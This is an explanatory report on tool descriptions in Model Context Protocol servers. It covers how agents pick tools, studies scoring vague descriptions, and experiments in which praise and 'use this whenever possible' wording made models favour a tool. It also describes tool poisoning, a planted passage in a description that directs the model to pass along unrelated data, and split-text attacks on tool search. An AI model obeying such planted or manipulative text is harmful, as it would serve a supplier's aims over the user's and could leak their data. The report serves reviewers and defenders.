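# Vague and Misleading Tool Descriptions in Agent Tool Servers

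## How an agent learns what a tool does

A tool description is a short text in which a software supplier explains to an AI model what a piece of software does and when to use it. The model decides whether to run the software based on that text, usually with no other information about it.

An AI agent is a program built around a language model. The model only produces text. The program turns some of that text into actions, such as searching a database or editing a file, and returns the result to the model, whose output determines the next step. The agent performs each action by calling a tool, which is a function that someone has written and made available to agents. Often neither the agent's developer nor its user knows the person who wrote the tool.

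The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that AI applications use to find and call such tools. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a replacement for the custom connectors developers had been building for each data source. The project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, under the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software kits in the 30 days to November 23, 2026, up from about 90 million in November 2025. Automated builds inflate these counts, so the growth is more informative than the totals.

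The host is the application the user works in, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. It runs the model, or connects to it, and forwards the model's tool calls. The tool server is the program that offers the tools. It can run on the user's machine or on the supplier's. The developer guide of the Model Context Protocol describes a filesystem server that Claude Desktop launches locally and a server from the company Sentry that runs on Sentry's platform. Inside the host, a component called a client handles the connection to each server.

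### One call, step by step

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows a single request through an agent. A user wants to know Apple's income in the third quarter of 2025, and the agent is connected to a server with financial data.

1. The host sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns a definition of each tool it offers.
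2. The host puts these definitions into the model's context, which is the text the model works from when it answers, together with the user's question. A host with several servers merges all their tools into one list.
3. The model picks `get_financial_statement` and fills in the parameters: `AAPL` for the company, and the quarterly income statement for the type of document.
4. The host forwards this to the server as a `tools/call` request, perhaps after asking the user for permission.
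5. The server runs the code behind that name and returns a result. The host passes the result to the model, which writes its answer or calls another tool.

Since the July 2026 revision, every request stands alone, without an opening handshake or a session, and the list in step 1 includes a hint about how long the host may keep it, according to the release notes of the Model Context Protocol (2026). The specification page, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), gives an example of five minutes. A server may change its list over time, so the definition a model reads today can differ from the one somebody approved last month.

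The model receives the supplier's text in step 2. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the company's interface builds a special system prompt (the opening text that instructs a model how to behave) for Claude from the tool definitions and any system prompt the application's developer has written. The supplier's text and the developer's instructions therefore arrive together. Some hosts save space by letting the model search for tools on demand, but the model still chooses among them by their descriptions.

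When a model plans, it can see a tool's definition but not the code behind it. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "visibility gap". A coding agent could open the source files of a server on the same machine if it had access to them, but nothing in the call sequence requires it to. If the server is remote, there may be no file to open.

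The server also has limited information. The design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) keep the full conversation with the host and give a server only the context it needs. In the Apple example, that would be a ticker symbol and a document type. The server cannot tell from these whether its tool suits what the user wanted, so a mistaken choice in step 3 looks like any other valid call.

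### What a tool definition contains

Here is a complete definition of an invented tool, `sync_notes`:

```json
{
  "name": "sync_notes",
  "title": "Note Sync",
  "description": "Sync notes.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "folder": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Folder that holds the notes"
      }
    },
    "required": ["folder"]
  }
}
```

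- `name` identifies the tool in a call. The standard asks for unique names only within one server, so two servers can each offer a tool called `search`.
- `title` is a display name for people.
- `description` is free text. The model uses it to judge what the tool does and whether it fits the task.
- `inputSchema` lists the parameters and their types, and marks the ones that the model must supply. Each parameter can have a description of its own, which is more free text from the supplier.

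A supplier can add icons, a schema for the tool's output, and annotations, which are optional hints such as whether the tool only reads data. The Model Context Protocol's schema reference requires only the name and the input schema. The description is optional, and the reference likens it to a "hint" for the model. A server could omit it and still comply with the standard, so even a description as short as "Sync notes." exceeds the requirement.

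Behind the name is this code:

```python
def sync_notes(folder):
    for note in read_notes(folder):
        cloud.upload(note)              # full text, to the supplier's cloud
    for note_id in cloud.deleted_ids():
        delete_local(folder, note_id)   # deleted remotely, so deleted here
    analytics.send("sync_notes", calls=1)
    return "Notes synced."
```

The function uploads every note in the folder to the supplier's cloud, deletes local notes that were deleted remotely, and sends a usage count to an analytics service. Nothing in the description is false, but a developer might not think these behaviors worth mentioning because plenty of sync software does the same.

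Suppose a user tells the agent, "Make sure my notes are backed up." A backup would keep a note that the user had accidentally deleted on a phone, but this tool deletes the laptop copy too. The model has only two words from which to infer this difference, and the result it gets back, "Notes synced.", doesn't mention the deletion. If the notes include medical records or a client's papers, the upload may be more serious than the deletion, and the description doesn't mention it either.

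Shi and colleagues describe a weather tool whose code also saves the requested city in a local history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don't believe everything you read*, show a function that looks up a user's profile and also overwrites the time of last access in the database. Both examples are made up, but programmers write code like this every day without meaning any harm.

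### Three readers

The model is the first to read a tool's definition. It normally receives the name, description and input schema exactly as the supplier wrote them.

The second is the person who approves the tool, either a user at a laptop or an administrator deciding for a whole company. The specification of the Model Context Protocol classes tools as "arbitrary code execution". Hosts must obtain the user's consent before invoking any tool, and users should understand what each tool does before they authorize it, but the protocol itself cannot enforce these principles, according to the specification. Hosts should also make clear which tools the model has, ask for confirmation of operations, and show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. For `sync_notes`, a dialog that followed this advice would show the tool's name and the path of a folder. It would not show the destination of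 the notes or the deletions, because they are not inputs. Many users get less than this. Most hosts treat installing a server as the sign that the user trusts it and draw no finer distinctions, according to a March post by the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026).

The third reader works for a registry, meaning a public catalogue of servers, or for a security team, and may not have seen the code. The official registry of the Model Context Protocol mainly hosts metadata and checks that whoever publishes under a name owns the matching GitHub account or web domain. It leaves security scanning to the package registries that distribute the code and to the marketplaces that reuse its listings. Its moderators remove malware and spam, and its moderation policy defines spam to include a server whose description is full of marketing copy and whose code does something unrelated. The moderators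 leave low-quality servers and servers with security flaws in place, so `sync_notes` could easily stay listed. A company's own reviewer can read the source of a server that runs locally, but for a remote server may have only the definition, the supplier's documents and the results of a test run.

### Four ways a description can fail

Keep the code of `sync_notes` as it is and change only the description. The failures that result call for different checks.

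| Failure | Description of `sync_notes` | What is wrong | What a reviewer needs to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | "Sync notes." | True, but omits the upload, the deletions and the usage count | The text, and a list of questions that it ought to answer |
| Inaccurate | "Backs up notes to the cloud. Local files stay unchanged." | False: the code deletes local files | The text and the code, or the text and a test run |
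| Promotional | "The fastest and most trusted way to handle notes." | Praise where facts should be, worded to get the tool chosen | The text, and a trial of the tool against equivalent ones |
| Poisoned | "Sync notes.", then a passage directing the model to pass along data that has nothing to do with notes | Gives the model a task that the user never set | The whole definition as the model receives it, parameter descriptions included |

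The inaccurate description may have been correct at first. Perhaps the first release only uploaded notes, and the developer added the deletions a year later without updating the description.

Promotional wording such as "most trusted" is hard to call false because nobody can test it. It affects the model's choice in step 3, where the model may pass over a tool with a plainer, more honest description.

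Tool poisoning doesn't require malicious code. The planted passage takes effect once the definition enters the model's context, before the server has run anything, and a reviewer who compares the description with the code may find that they match on how the tool handles notes. For this reason, Shi and colleagues distinguish tool poisoning, which aims to steer the model, from description-code inconsistency, in which the description doesn't match what the code does. A single description can have both problems.

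The line between uninformative and inaccurate is less firm than the table suggests, because it depends on what a reader takes "sync" to imply. Someone who has used a two-way sync service expects deletions to carry over, while someone who hasn't may think of copying. Shi and colleagues count both failures as inconsistencies. Their category includes undisclosed side effects, even where every sentence in the description is true, and descriptions too vague to pin down, such as "process local files" for a tool that only searches for files by name. By that measure, `sync_notes` is already inconsistent. The broad category makes sense for measuring how often models act on wrong assumptions about a tool. A reviewer writing to a supplier will still want to separate false descriptions from incomplete ones, because the supplier can add a missing detail, such as the upload, without admitting that the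 description was false.

None of these labels shows what the author intended. The words "Sync notes." could come from a developer in a hurry or from one who knew that mentioning the upload would put people off, and the text and code would be the same either way. Shi and colleagues record inconsistencies regardless of intent, and the innocent causes they list are imprecise specifications, outdated documentation and features that changed over time. Even an instruction to call one tool before another may be honest advice about the order of operations. Evidence about intent has to come from elsewhere, such as the version history or the supplier's response to a question. Whatever the motive, the notes are in the supplier's cloud, so it makes sense to base approval on what the tool does.

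### One text as specification and instruction

Programmers have always written terse descriptions of their functions, and until recently this did little harm. The reader was another programmer, who could try the function, read its code or ask a colleague, and who did so once, while building something. In an agent, a model reads the description while working on the user's task and may act on it within seconds. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude decides when to call a tool based on the user's request and the tool's description.

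Hasan and colleagues argue that a tool description is both a specification and a prompt. It sets out the tool's expected behavior and the limits on its parameters, and its wording shapes how the model reasons and what it does next. The specification page has an example of one sentence that serves both purposes. A server that keeps a shopping basket for the model should state in the description how long the basket lasts, say 24 hours without activity, so that the model can take this into account before creating one.

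Li and colleagues call the description a behavioral contract between the server, the model and the user, but note that the protocol does not enforce it. They contrast this with Android, where an app must pass explicit permission checks however its developer describes it. A local MCP server often runs with broad privileges on the user's machine, and the description does not restrict them. If the supplier of `sync_notes` added "never deletes local files" to the text, that could lead the model to choose the tool for a backup, but the code would still delete files.

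## Writing a description that informs, and spotting one that does not

A reviewer can judge from the text alone how much a tool description leaves unspecified. Hasan and colleagues developed a rubric for this with six components, each scored from 1 to 5. They based it on Anthropic's documentation and 15 other sources, including tutorials, blog posts and Reddit threads.

| Component | What earns a 5 | What earns a 1 | Tools scoring below 3 |
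|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Function, behavior and returned data, in precise language | Purpose unclear or missing | 56.0% |
| Usage guidelines | When to use the tool and when not to | No guidance | 89.3% |
| Limitations | What the tool does not return, its scope and important constraints | No limitations or caveats | 89.8% |
| Parameter explanation | Type, meaning, effect, and required or default status of every parameter | No explanation, or only the schema | 84.3% |
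| Length and completeness | Four or more substantive sentences | A single phrase or fragment | 79.1% |
| Examples | Prose that stands on its own, with any examples as a supplement | Examples without any explanation | 77.9% |

The minimum acceptable score is 3. For a tool's purpose, a 3 means a basic explanation that lacks detail about behavior or output. Hasan and colleagues count any lower score as a defect, or "smell", programmers' term for a sign of trouble that may not be an actual error.

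Three small models scored the descriptions: GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Qwen3-30B. They come from different companies, which reduces the influence of any one model's biases, and the average of their scores decided the result. The cutoff can be harsh. For the purpose of a tool called `airbnb_search`, the scores were 3, 2 and 3, an average of about 2.7, so the tool counts as defective even though two models rated its purpose adequate. Their scores agreed well on five components and moderately on examples.

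Only models scored the descriptions, because Hasan and colleagues reason that models are the ones that have to interpret them. The scores are therefore a reasonable guide to whether a description helps an agent, but they are less reliable for judging whether it informs the person who approves the tool.

### Nearly every description falls short somewhere

Of the 856 tools from 103 servers, 97.1% had at least one defect in their descriptions. More than half did not state their purpose clearly, though the tools as a whole did better on purpose than on any other component.

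Companies such as GitHub, PayPal and Microsoft maintained 23 of the servers, and independent developers maintained the other 80. Hasan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two groups on any component. With only 23 official servers, the comparison could have missed a modest difference, but the result gives reviewers no reason to skip checking a tool because a well-known company made it. PayPal's `create_invoice` had the description "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." A reader can't tell from this whether PayPal also sends the invoice to the customer.

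The 97.1% figure needs some care, because a single low score out of six is enough to count. The parameter item is especially strict. A description gets 1 point if the explanation appears only in the input schema, even though the host also gives the model the schema. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,856 tools from 100 GitHub projects and found that the parameter text in the schema included constraints, such as input requirements, for 77.21% of them. The two samples differ, but many parameters that the rubric counts as opaque are probably explained in the schema.

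The free-text descriptions seemed to lack detail in both studies. Shi, Fu and colleagues found that 65.19% stated only the tool's basic function, usually in a single sentence. Only 7.00% mentioned a security restriction, a limit on access or a way to avoid misuse.

The rubric also gives every defect the same weight. A calculator counts as defective if its description doesn't say when to use it, though that omission hardly matters, while a tool whose description doesn't mention that it deletes files might pass. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a study of 10,831 servers that uses 18 categories of defect, notes that there is no agreed standard for these descriptions. The 97.1% therefore shows how rarely suppliers follow the usual writing advice, not how many tools are dangerous.

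### A missing date format

Hasan and colleagues illustrate the practical harm with a scenario about two versions of a real tool. An engineer connects a finance assistant to a popular Yahoo Finance server, whose tool `get_historical_stock_prices` works well for requests such as last month's prices. But when users start asking questions like "What happened around last March?", the answers become slow and expensive. The logs show the model is fetching several years of prices to answer a question about a few weeks.

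The description lists eleven permitted values for the `period` parameter, from one day to the maximum available. It mentions "start and end" as an alternative but doesn't list them as parameters or give a date format, so the model falls back on `period`, which it has enough information to use. A period runs back from the present, so reaching last March can require fetching a year of data or more.

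The engineer switches to a modified copy of the server, whose description lists `start_date` and `end_date` and gives the format as yyyy-mm-dd. The model now fetches only the weeks it needs. This version also leaves out `period`, so part of the improvement may come from removing that option. The scenario includes no measurements that would separate the effects of the two changes.

A reviewer could have caught the problem without running anything, because the prose description mentioned two inputs that were missing from the parameter list. Comparing the description with the list takes a few seconds and works on any tool.

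### What fuller descriptions changed

Hasan and colleagues then tested whether better descriptions help agents in general. They had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the tool descriptions in MCP-Universe, a benchmark with 231 tasks in six domains, 18 servers and 202 tools. To get realistic examples and limitations, they first ran tools on at least two tasks each, one meant to succeed and one meant to fail. For instance, a request for share prices on a single day returned no data, which showed that the tool needs a range of dates.

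Four models attempted the tasks. A task succeeded only if the result passed all of its automatic checks.

| Model | Success, original descriptions | Success, rewritten | Average steps, original | Average steps, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.18% | 29.44% | 5.24 | 8.08 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.91% | 25.97% | 7.78 | 14.06 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.68% | 25.25% | 7.33 | 14.79 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.58% | 21.21% | 9.46 | 6.97 |

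The median gain in success was 5.85 percentage points, and the median increase in steps was 67.46%. Some of the extra steps were useful. In one Google Maps task, the agent took 19 steps instead of 9 and passed 10 of the 11 checks instead of 8, but the task still counted as a failure.

The evidence on steps is weaker than the median suggests. For the three models whose steps increased, Hasan and colleagues took the original figures from the benchmark's own publication because repeating those runs would have cost too much. For Qwen3-Next, they ran both versions under the same conditions, and the average number of steps fell by about a quarter. That model also received a shorter rewrite, without examples or parameter explanations, to save space. The other models' extra steps could come from longer descriptions, different test setups, or both. The evidence for the gain in success is stronger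 because the gain also appeared in the controlled comparison.

Results got worse in 4 of the 24 combinations of model and domain (16.67%). Three of these losses were one task each, which chance could easily explain. In the fourth, GLM-4.5 solved five fewer of the 55 web search tasks, but the new runs used a different search server. The clearest gains were in finance, the domain of the Yahoo tool, where all four models improved by 15 to 32.5 points.

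These models date from 2025, and each still failed more than 70% of the tasks with the better descriptions. A newer model may get a date format right more often without being told, which would shrink the benefit, but it can't infer a deletion that the description doesn't mention.

#### Which parts helped

In a further test on five combinations of model and domain, Hasan and colleagues first removed only the examples, then tried the purpose with just one other component at a time. No selection of components worked best in all five combinations.

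On the finance tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 40% of the time with the original descriptions and 57.5% with the full rewrites. It reached 67.5% when the descriptions contained only the purpose and usage guidelines, but 40% when they contained only the purpose and parameter explanations. On the location tasks, it did best with the full rewrites. Removing the examples made no statistically significant difference, but each domain had only 19 to 55 tasks, so a small effect would have been hard to detect.

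The price tool's description suggests why guidelines helped in finance. Its guidelines included a fact that a model could hardly guess: the end date should be a day later than expected, because the tool returns the previous day's closing price. But its limitations contained a puzzling remark that a contradiction about the availability of intraday data needed to be resolved first. GPT-4.1 mini had apparently detected a problem in the original text and mentioned it in the new description without fixing it.

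Somebody should therefore check a model's draft before publishing it, but the drafting need not take long. *A Single Rewrite Suffices* (2026) tested skill descriptions in a working product. Skills are packaged instructions that an agent loads when they fit the task. One rewrite by a model achieved most of the available improvement in choosing the right skill.

### The cost of longer descriptions

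Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tool definitions use tokens before the user asks anything, and according to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, customers pay for them as input. In an example from Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025), the definitions of 58 tools on five servers take up about 55,000 tokens. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) reports that the definitions of all tools at PayPal came to 140,200 tokens, or 70.1% of a 200,000-token context.

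A long description burdens everyone who connects the server, including users who never call the tool, but not the supplier who wrote it.

Searching for tools on demand avoids most of this token use. In another of Anthropic's examples, it cut tool definitions from about 72,000 tokens to roughly 3,500, including the search tool and the few definitions it found. But the search matches words in tool names and descriptions, so it may miss a tool with a vague description.

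A writer can shorten a description by cutting praise and repetition first, then examples for simple parameters. A sentence about what the tool deletes takes perhaps 20 tokens, and neither the model nor the person approving the tool can get that information from the schema.

### Advice from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's documentation calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance". It recommends at least three or four sentences on what the tool does, when to use it and when not to, what each parameter means, and any important limitations. Much of the rubric comes from this advice.

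The documentation compares two descriptions of a tool called `get_stock_price`. The poor one is "Gets the stock price for a ticker." The good one adds that the ticker must belong to a company on a major US exchange, that the tool returns the latest trade price in dollars, and that it provides nothing else about the company. The poor description doesn't indicate whether the tool would work for a London share.

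Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* suggests describing a tool as one would to a new colleague, including the background that experienced people take for granted. A parameter called `user_id`, for example, is clearer than one called `user`. The post also recommends testing each change, because small differences in wording can have unexpected effects. When Anthropic launched its web search tool, Claude kept needlessly adding "2025" to searches, which biased the results. Anthropic fixed this by improving the tool's description.

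OpenAI has a similar check, the "intern test". A function passes if an intern could use it correctly with only the information the model has. If it fails, the developer should add the answers to the intern's questions to the text. OpenAI also recommends explaining in the system prompt when to use each function. That works for a developer who writes both the application and its tools, but the supplier of an MCP tool doesn't control the system prompt and has to put this guidance in the description.

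Anthropic and OpenAI disagree somewhat about examples. In Anthropic's internal tests, sample inputs raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90%, while OpenAI warns that examples may make reasoning models perform worse. Hasan and colleagues found no clear effect either way, but they added examples to the descriptions of all kinds of tools, whereas Anthropic put sample inputs in a separate field and tested them on difficult parameters. An example is probably worth including for a nested form with many optional fields, but the single `folder` parameter of `sync_notes` doesn't need one.

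Most of this advice is about getting a model to call the right tool correctly. Even the good description of `get_stock_price` doesn't say whether the supplier logs the requests or charges for them. Few people would mind that for a stock price, but these omissions matter more in a tool that handles private notes.

### Rewriting "Sync notes."

By the rubric's wording, "Sync notes." would score about 2 for purpose and 1 for every other component. That is close to the benchmark's median scores before the rewrites, which were 2 for purpose, 1.3 for length and 1 for everything else.

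A supplier who wanted a better score could publish this:

> Syncs only the notes in the given folder and returns a confirmation, not the text of the notes. Use it when the user asks to sync notes, not to search or edit them. `folder` is a required text parameter that gives the folder's path.

This description would probably earn 4 or 5 points on every component. It explains when to use the tool, what the parameter does and what the tool doesn't return. It is also consistent with the code, yet an agent that has to back up the user's notes could still choose this tool and delete some of them.

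A more informative version is about as long:

> Uploads the full text of every note in `folder` to Note Sync's cloud, then deletes from `folder` any note already deleted from the cloud. It is meant for sending local notes to the cloud, not for backup, because deleting a note on another device also removes the copy here. It does not download notes, and each call sends a usage count, without note text, to an analytics service.

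Each addition helps someone make a decision:

- **"The full text of every note"** lets the user decide whether this folder may leave the computer. A therapist might keep client notes elsewhere, or choose a folder without them.
- **"To Note Sync's cloud"** identifies the recipient, so an administrator can check whether the company allows its data to go there.
- **"Then deletes from `folder`"** gives the user a reason to require confirmation for every call, or to make a copy first.
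- **"Do not use it as a backup"** lets the model reject the tool when the user says, "Make sure my notes are backed up."
- **"It does not download notes"** corrects an impression that the word "sync" easily creates. The model can warn the user that notes written on a phone won't appear on the laptop.
- **"A usage count, without note text"** lets a reviewer decide whether the analytics are acceptable without first asking the supplier what they contain.

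This version could score lower on the rubric than the previous one. It would lose a point or two for parameter explanation because only the schema gives the type of `folder` and marks it as required. It may not gain any points for mentioning the deletion.

Better wording makes it clear that a call may delete notes, but the model still has no way to upload them without that risk. Splitting the tool into one for uploading and one for applying deletions would solve the problem. The review checklist for Anthropic's directory of servers similarly requires suppliers to split tools that accept both read and write requests, even if the description explains the difference. It also recommends separate tools for creating, updating and deleting data.

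### Looking for what is missing

The rubric has no separate item for side effects. A supplier could mention them under purpose or limitations, but if the supplier omits them, scorers who see only the text may not notice.

Glama (2026), which runs a public catalogue of servers, includes "behavioral transparency" in its six-part score. According to the catalogue page for one server, Glama's *mu*, this item covers whether the description discloses side effects, authorization requirements, rate limits or destructive behavior. It may remind a supplier to disclose a deletion they forgot to mention. But the scorer still can't tell whether the description is complete, because one that omits a deletion looks the same as one for a tool that deletes nothing.

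Suppliers can help by stating what a tool doesn't do when a reader might worry that it does. For example, "Does not change local files" is more useful than saying nothing, and a reviewer can test it.

Anthropic's directory policy requires tool descriptions to be narrow and unambiguous. It separately requires them to match what the tool does, with no unexpected functions. A reviewer can judge only the first requirement from the description alone.

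With only the text, these questions find most of the gaps:

1. Does the main verb describe a specific effect? "Sync", "manage" and "process" can each include reading, copying and deleting. "Upload", "overwrite" and "delete" are clearer.
2. What will be different after the call, on this computer and elsewhere, and can the user undo it?
3. Which data leaves the computer, and who receives it? "The API" is too vague an answer. Anthropic's checklist rejects "Makes a request to the API" as a description for tools that let the model write its own queries.
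4. Can a call cost money or use up a quota?
5. When would this be the wrong tool?
6. Does the schema list every input that the prose mentions, with its format?

The answers matter more for some tools than for others. If a calculator's description leaves the fifth question unanswered, the agent may waste a call or two. If a tool can write, send or delete and its description leaves the second or third question unanswered, the reviewer should ask the supplier for the answer before approving the tool.

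## How models choose between tools, and how wording sways them

A user who connects several servers often ends up with more than one tool for the same job. The model has to choose between them using only the request and the tools' definitions. *From Docs to Descriptions* expresses the choice as a formula, slightly adapted here:

```
t* = argmax P(t | q, M)
```

In this formula, q is the user's request, and M is the list of tool names, descriptions and input schemas that the model reads. P(t | q, M) is the probability that the model calls tool t given q and M. "Argmax" picks the tool with the highest probability, which is t*. The formula doesn't include the tools' code, so a supplier can raise a tool's chances of being called without changing what the tool does. Because M covers the whole list, those chances also depend on the other tools in the list and the tool's position.

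Suppose the agent has `sync_notes` and a second invented tool, `copy_notes`, which saves a dated copy of the notes and deletes nothing. The user says, "Make sure my notes are backed up." If the descriptions are "Sync notes." and "Copy notes.", the model might call `sync_notes` with probability 0.5, `copy_notes` with probability 0.3 and neither with probability 0.2.

The model can miss a suitable tool and call nothing, perhaps telling the user that it can't make backups, or it can call the wrong tool, as it would here. *From Docs to Descriptions* attributes missed tools to descriptions that aren't specific enough to match the request, and wrong choices to descriptions so general that they match too much. Missing the backup tool is a nuisance the user will probably notice, but a wrong call to `sync_notes` may delete notes and then report success.

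### A search may come first

When a catalogue is large, most of its tool definitions may never enter the model's context. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence: a search system finds a few tools whose text resembles the request, the host adds their definitions to the context, and the model picks one. The search has to find the right tool, and the model has to pick it. If the search finds it 60% of the time and the model picks it in 90% of those cases, the user gets the right tool 54% of the time.

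The first stage, shortlisting tools for the model, can be the weaker one. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) tested shortlists on ToolBench, a collection of 3,251 tools. A shortlist of five contained the right tool for 64.7% of requests, so for the other 35.3% the model could not have chosen correctly from the list.

Longer lists contain the right tool more often, but they also give the model more tools to choose from. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) points out that a list can include the right tool almost every time and still be hardly better than a random selection of the same length. Adjusting the length to the request seems to help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time when the search system did this, compared with 87.1% when the model always saw five tools. The gap was wider, 76.8% to 60.9%, on requests where the search had found the right tool but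 not ranked it first.

The search that shortlists tools and the model that chooses from the shortlist both depend on the supplier's text. A vague description can keep a tool off the shortlist, and a supplier can also exploit the search. Blankenstein and colleagues cite an attack in which the attacker writes one part of a tool's entry for the search system and another for the model.

### Eighteen kinds of defect

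*From Docs to Descriptions* measured which faults in a tool's description make models less likely to choose it. The researchers collected 10,831 servers from GitHub and four public catalogues by March 2025. They extracted the tools' descriptions and code, then had GPT-4o mini compare the two and group the problems it found. They arranged the resulting 18 categories under four qualities of a good description.

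| Quality | Defects, with number of cases | Chosen when strong | Chosen when weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Repeated tool name (7,894); confusing account of the function (3,572); no guidance on when to call the tool (2,972); confusing guidance (1,583) | 17.8% | 6.2% |
| Accuracy | Wrong parameter meaning (3,449); unclear boundaries (1,137); undeclared behavior (931); behavior that doesn't exist (572); wrong parameter type (203); inconsistent behavior (72) | 15.9% | 7.1% |
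| Information completeness | No account of return values (3,093); no account of parameters (1,285); missing side effects (773); no parameter types (14) | 14.3% | 8.4% |
| Conciseness | Irrelevant details (2,904); too many technical terms (467); useless qualifiers (324); repetition (154) | 10.6% | 9.1% |

Repeated names are the most common defect, found in about 73% of the servers. Unlike the other defects, they may occur even when nothing is wrong with the text. A tool called `read_file` can have an excellent description and become confusing only when a second server offers another `read_file`. Descriptions that omit side effects, the defect that matters most to somebody approving a tool, account for only 773 cases. All these counts come from a small model's reading of other people's code, so they are more useful as a rough ranking than as exact measurements.

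The last two columns of the table come from an experiment with 10 types of server. The researchers had a model write several descriptions for the same code, each strong or weak in one quality. They gave the tools random identifiers so that the names couldn't influence the choice. GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, then chose between the tools for 100 requests per type of server, ranging from "Read file." to detailed requests with a full path and a reason.

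Describing a tool's functionality clearly raised its share of choices by 11.6 percentage points. Accurate descriptions raised it by 8.8 points and complete ones by 5.9. The study also reports the 1.5-point gain from conciseness as statistically significant, but a difference of 15 choices in 1,000 could easily be chance.

The effects depended on how detailed the request was. For the briefest requests, functionality mattered most, at 14.2 points. For the most detailed ones, accuracy (10.0) and functionality (9.5) mattered about equally, and the effect of completeness rose from 3.6 to 8.3. A tool that people ask for in two or three words therefore needs a very clear statement of purpose, and explaining a tool's parameters and results helps more when requests are detailed.

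The accuracy figure reflects how the model responded to descriptions that stated limits and parameter meanings precisely. The model had no way to tell whether a description was true, so a precise but false one would presumably have done just as well.

### One good description against four ordinary ones

In a second experiment, the researchers used 10 groups of five real servers. The servers in each group did the same job, such as handling file systems, calendars or databases. The researchers rewrote one server's description in each group to meet all four standards and left the other four unchanged. GPT-4o mini then chose among the five for 100 requests per group.

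If the descriptions made no difference, each server would get one fifth of the 1,000 requests, or 20%. The servers with rewritten descriptions got 72%, while each unchanged server averaged 7%, about a third of an even share. The study reports the rise from 20% to 72% as a 260% increase, or 3.6 times an even share.

The advantage appeared in every group, from 65% for location services to 81% for file systems. It was somewhat larger for brief requests (78%) than for detailed ones (68%). The researchers kept the rewritten descriptions close to the originals in length, so extra length probably doesn't explain the result.

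But 20% is the share each server would get if the choice were random, not necessarily the share these servers had before the rewrite. A server that already got 40% would have gained less than the headline figure, and one that got 5% would have gained more. The advantage also depends on the competing descriptions. If all five suppliers improved theirs equally, the average share would still be 20%, though the user might benefit from better calls.

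### Preferences without any advertising

Models rarely choose equivalent tools equally often. Blankenstein and colleagues assembled 10 groups of five interchangeable services, for tasks such as weather forecasts and language detection, with 100 requests per group. They ran each request five times, rotating the list so that every service came first once. Nobody had edited the descriptions to make models choose a service more often.

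They measured bias as the share of choices that would have to move to make the distribution even. Suppose one of five services gets 60% of the calls and the others get 10% each. An even share is 20%, so 40% of the calls would have to move from the first service to the others, and the bias is 0.40.

Across the seven models in the main comparison, average bias toward particular services ranged from 0.25 (DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp) to 0.37 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), and bias toward particular positions in the list ranged from 0.17 (Qwen3 235B) to 0.50 (DeepSeek). A model usually showed a strong preference for a service or for a position, and relied more on position when no service stood out. Five of the seven models tended to favor the same services, so switching models won't necessarily spread the calls more evenly.

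The best predictor of a service's share was how closely its description matched the wording of the request. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular services changed many choices, but the effect varied between groups. Even so, the measured features together explained less than 40% of the variation.

Training may explain some of the rest. When the researchers further trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 3.5 million tokens of text saturated with one service's metadata, that service's share rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. A supplier can't fix this kind of disadvantage by rewriting a description, and a reviewer can't see it in the text.

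In their remedy, a small model filters out the tools that can't handle the request, and the host picks at random from the rest. Of the tools the filter kept, 99.6% were suitable, but it also dropped about 11% of the suitable ones. Choosing at random is fair to suppliers, but it makes sense for users only if the remaining tools are interchangeable. `sync_notes` and `copy_notes` might both pass a filter for "can store notes", and a random choice between them would delete some people's notes.

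### Adding praise to a description

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, tested whether deliberately editing a tool's description could make models choose it more often. They took 258 tasks from a standard benchmark, each with one suitable tool, and added a copy of the tool that worked identically but had an edited description. They ran each task with the two tools in both orders because order alone had a large effect. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80.2% of trials and the second in 13.6%, while Qwen2.5-7B never used the second.

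The single edit that worked best was a sentence describing the tool as the most effective for its purpose, with an instruction to use it whenever possible.

| Addition to the description | GPT-4.1: edited vs. original | Qwen2.5-7B: edited vs. original |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of being the best, with an urging to call it | 78.3% vs. 10.5% | 66.9% vs. 8.5% |
| Claim of active maintenance | 79.7% vs. 18.6% | 47.7% vs. 27.1% |
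| Claim that OpenAI trusts the tool | 55.2% vs. 42.2% | 39.0% vs. 36.8% |
| Several such claims, an example and a longer text | 75.6% vs. 6.2% | 69.6% vs. 6.2% |

Models used the tool more than seven times as often as its rival after the first edit, and more than eleven times as often with the combination. Of the 10 models, o4-mini was the most sensitive to the assertive sentence, even though it is a reasoning model. It never correctly used the tool with the original description when the other copy included that sentence.

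The sentence combines praise with an instruction. With GPT-4.1, the praise alone produced a ratio of 4.4 to 1, the instruction alone 3.0 to 1, and both together 7.5 to 1. A supplier might defend the praise as ordinary marketing, but the instruction is already a mild form of the planted instructions that a later section covers.

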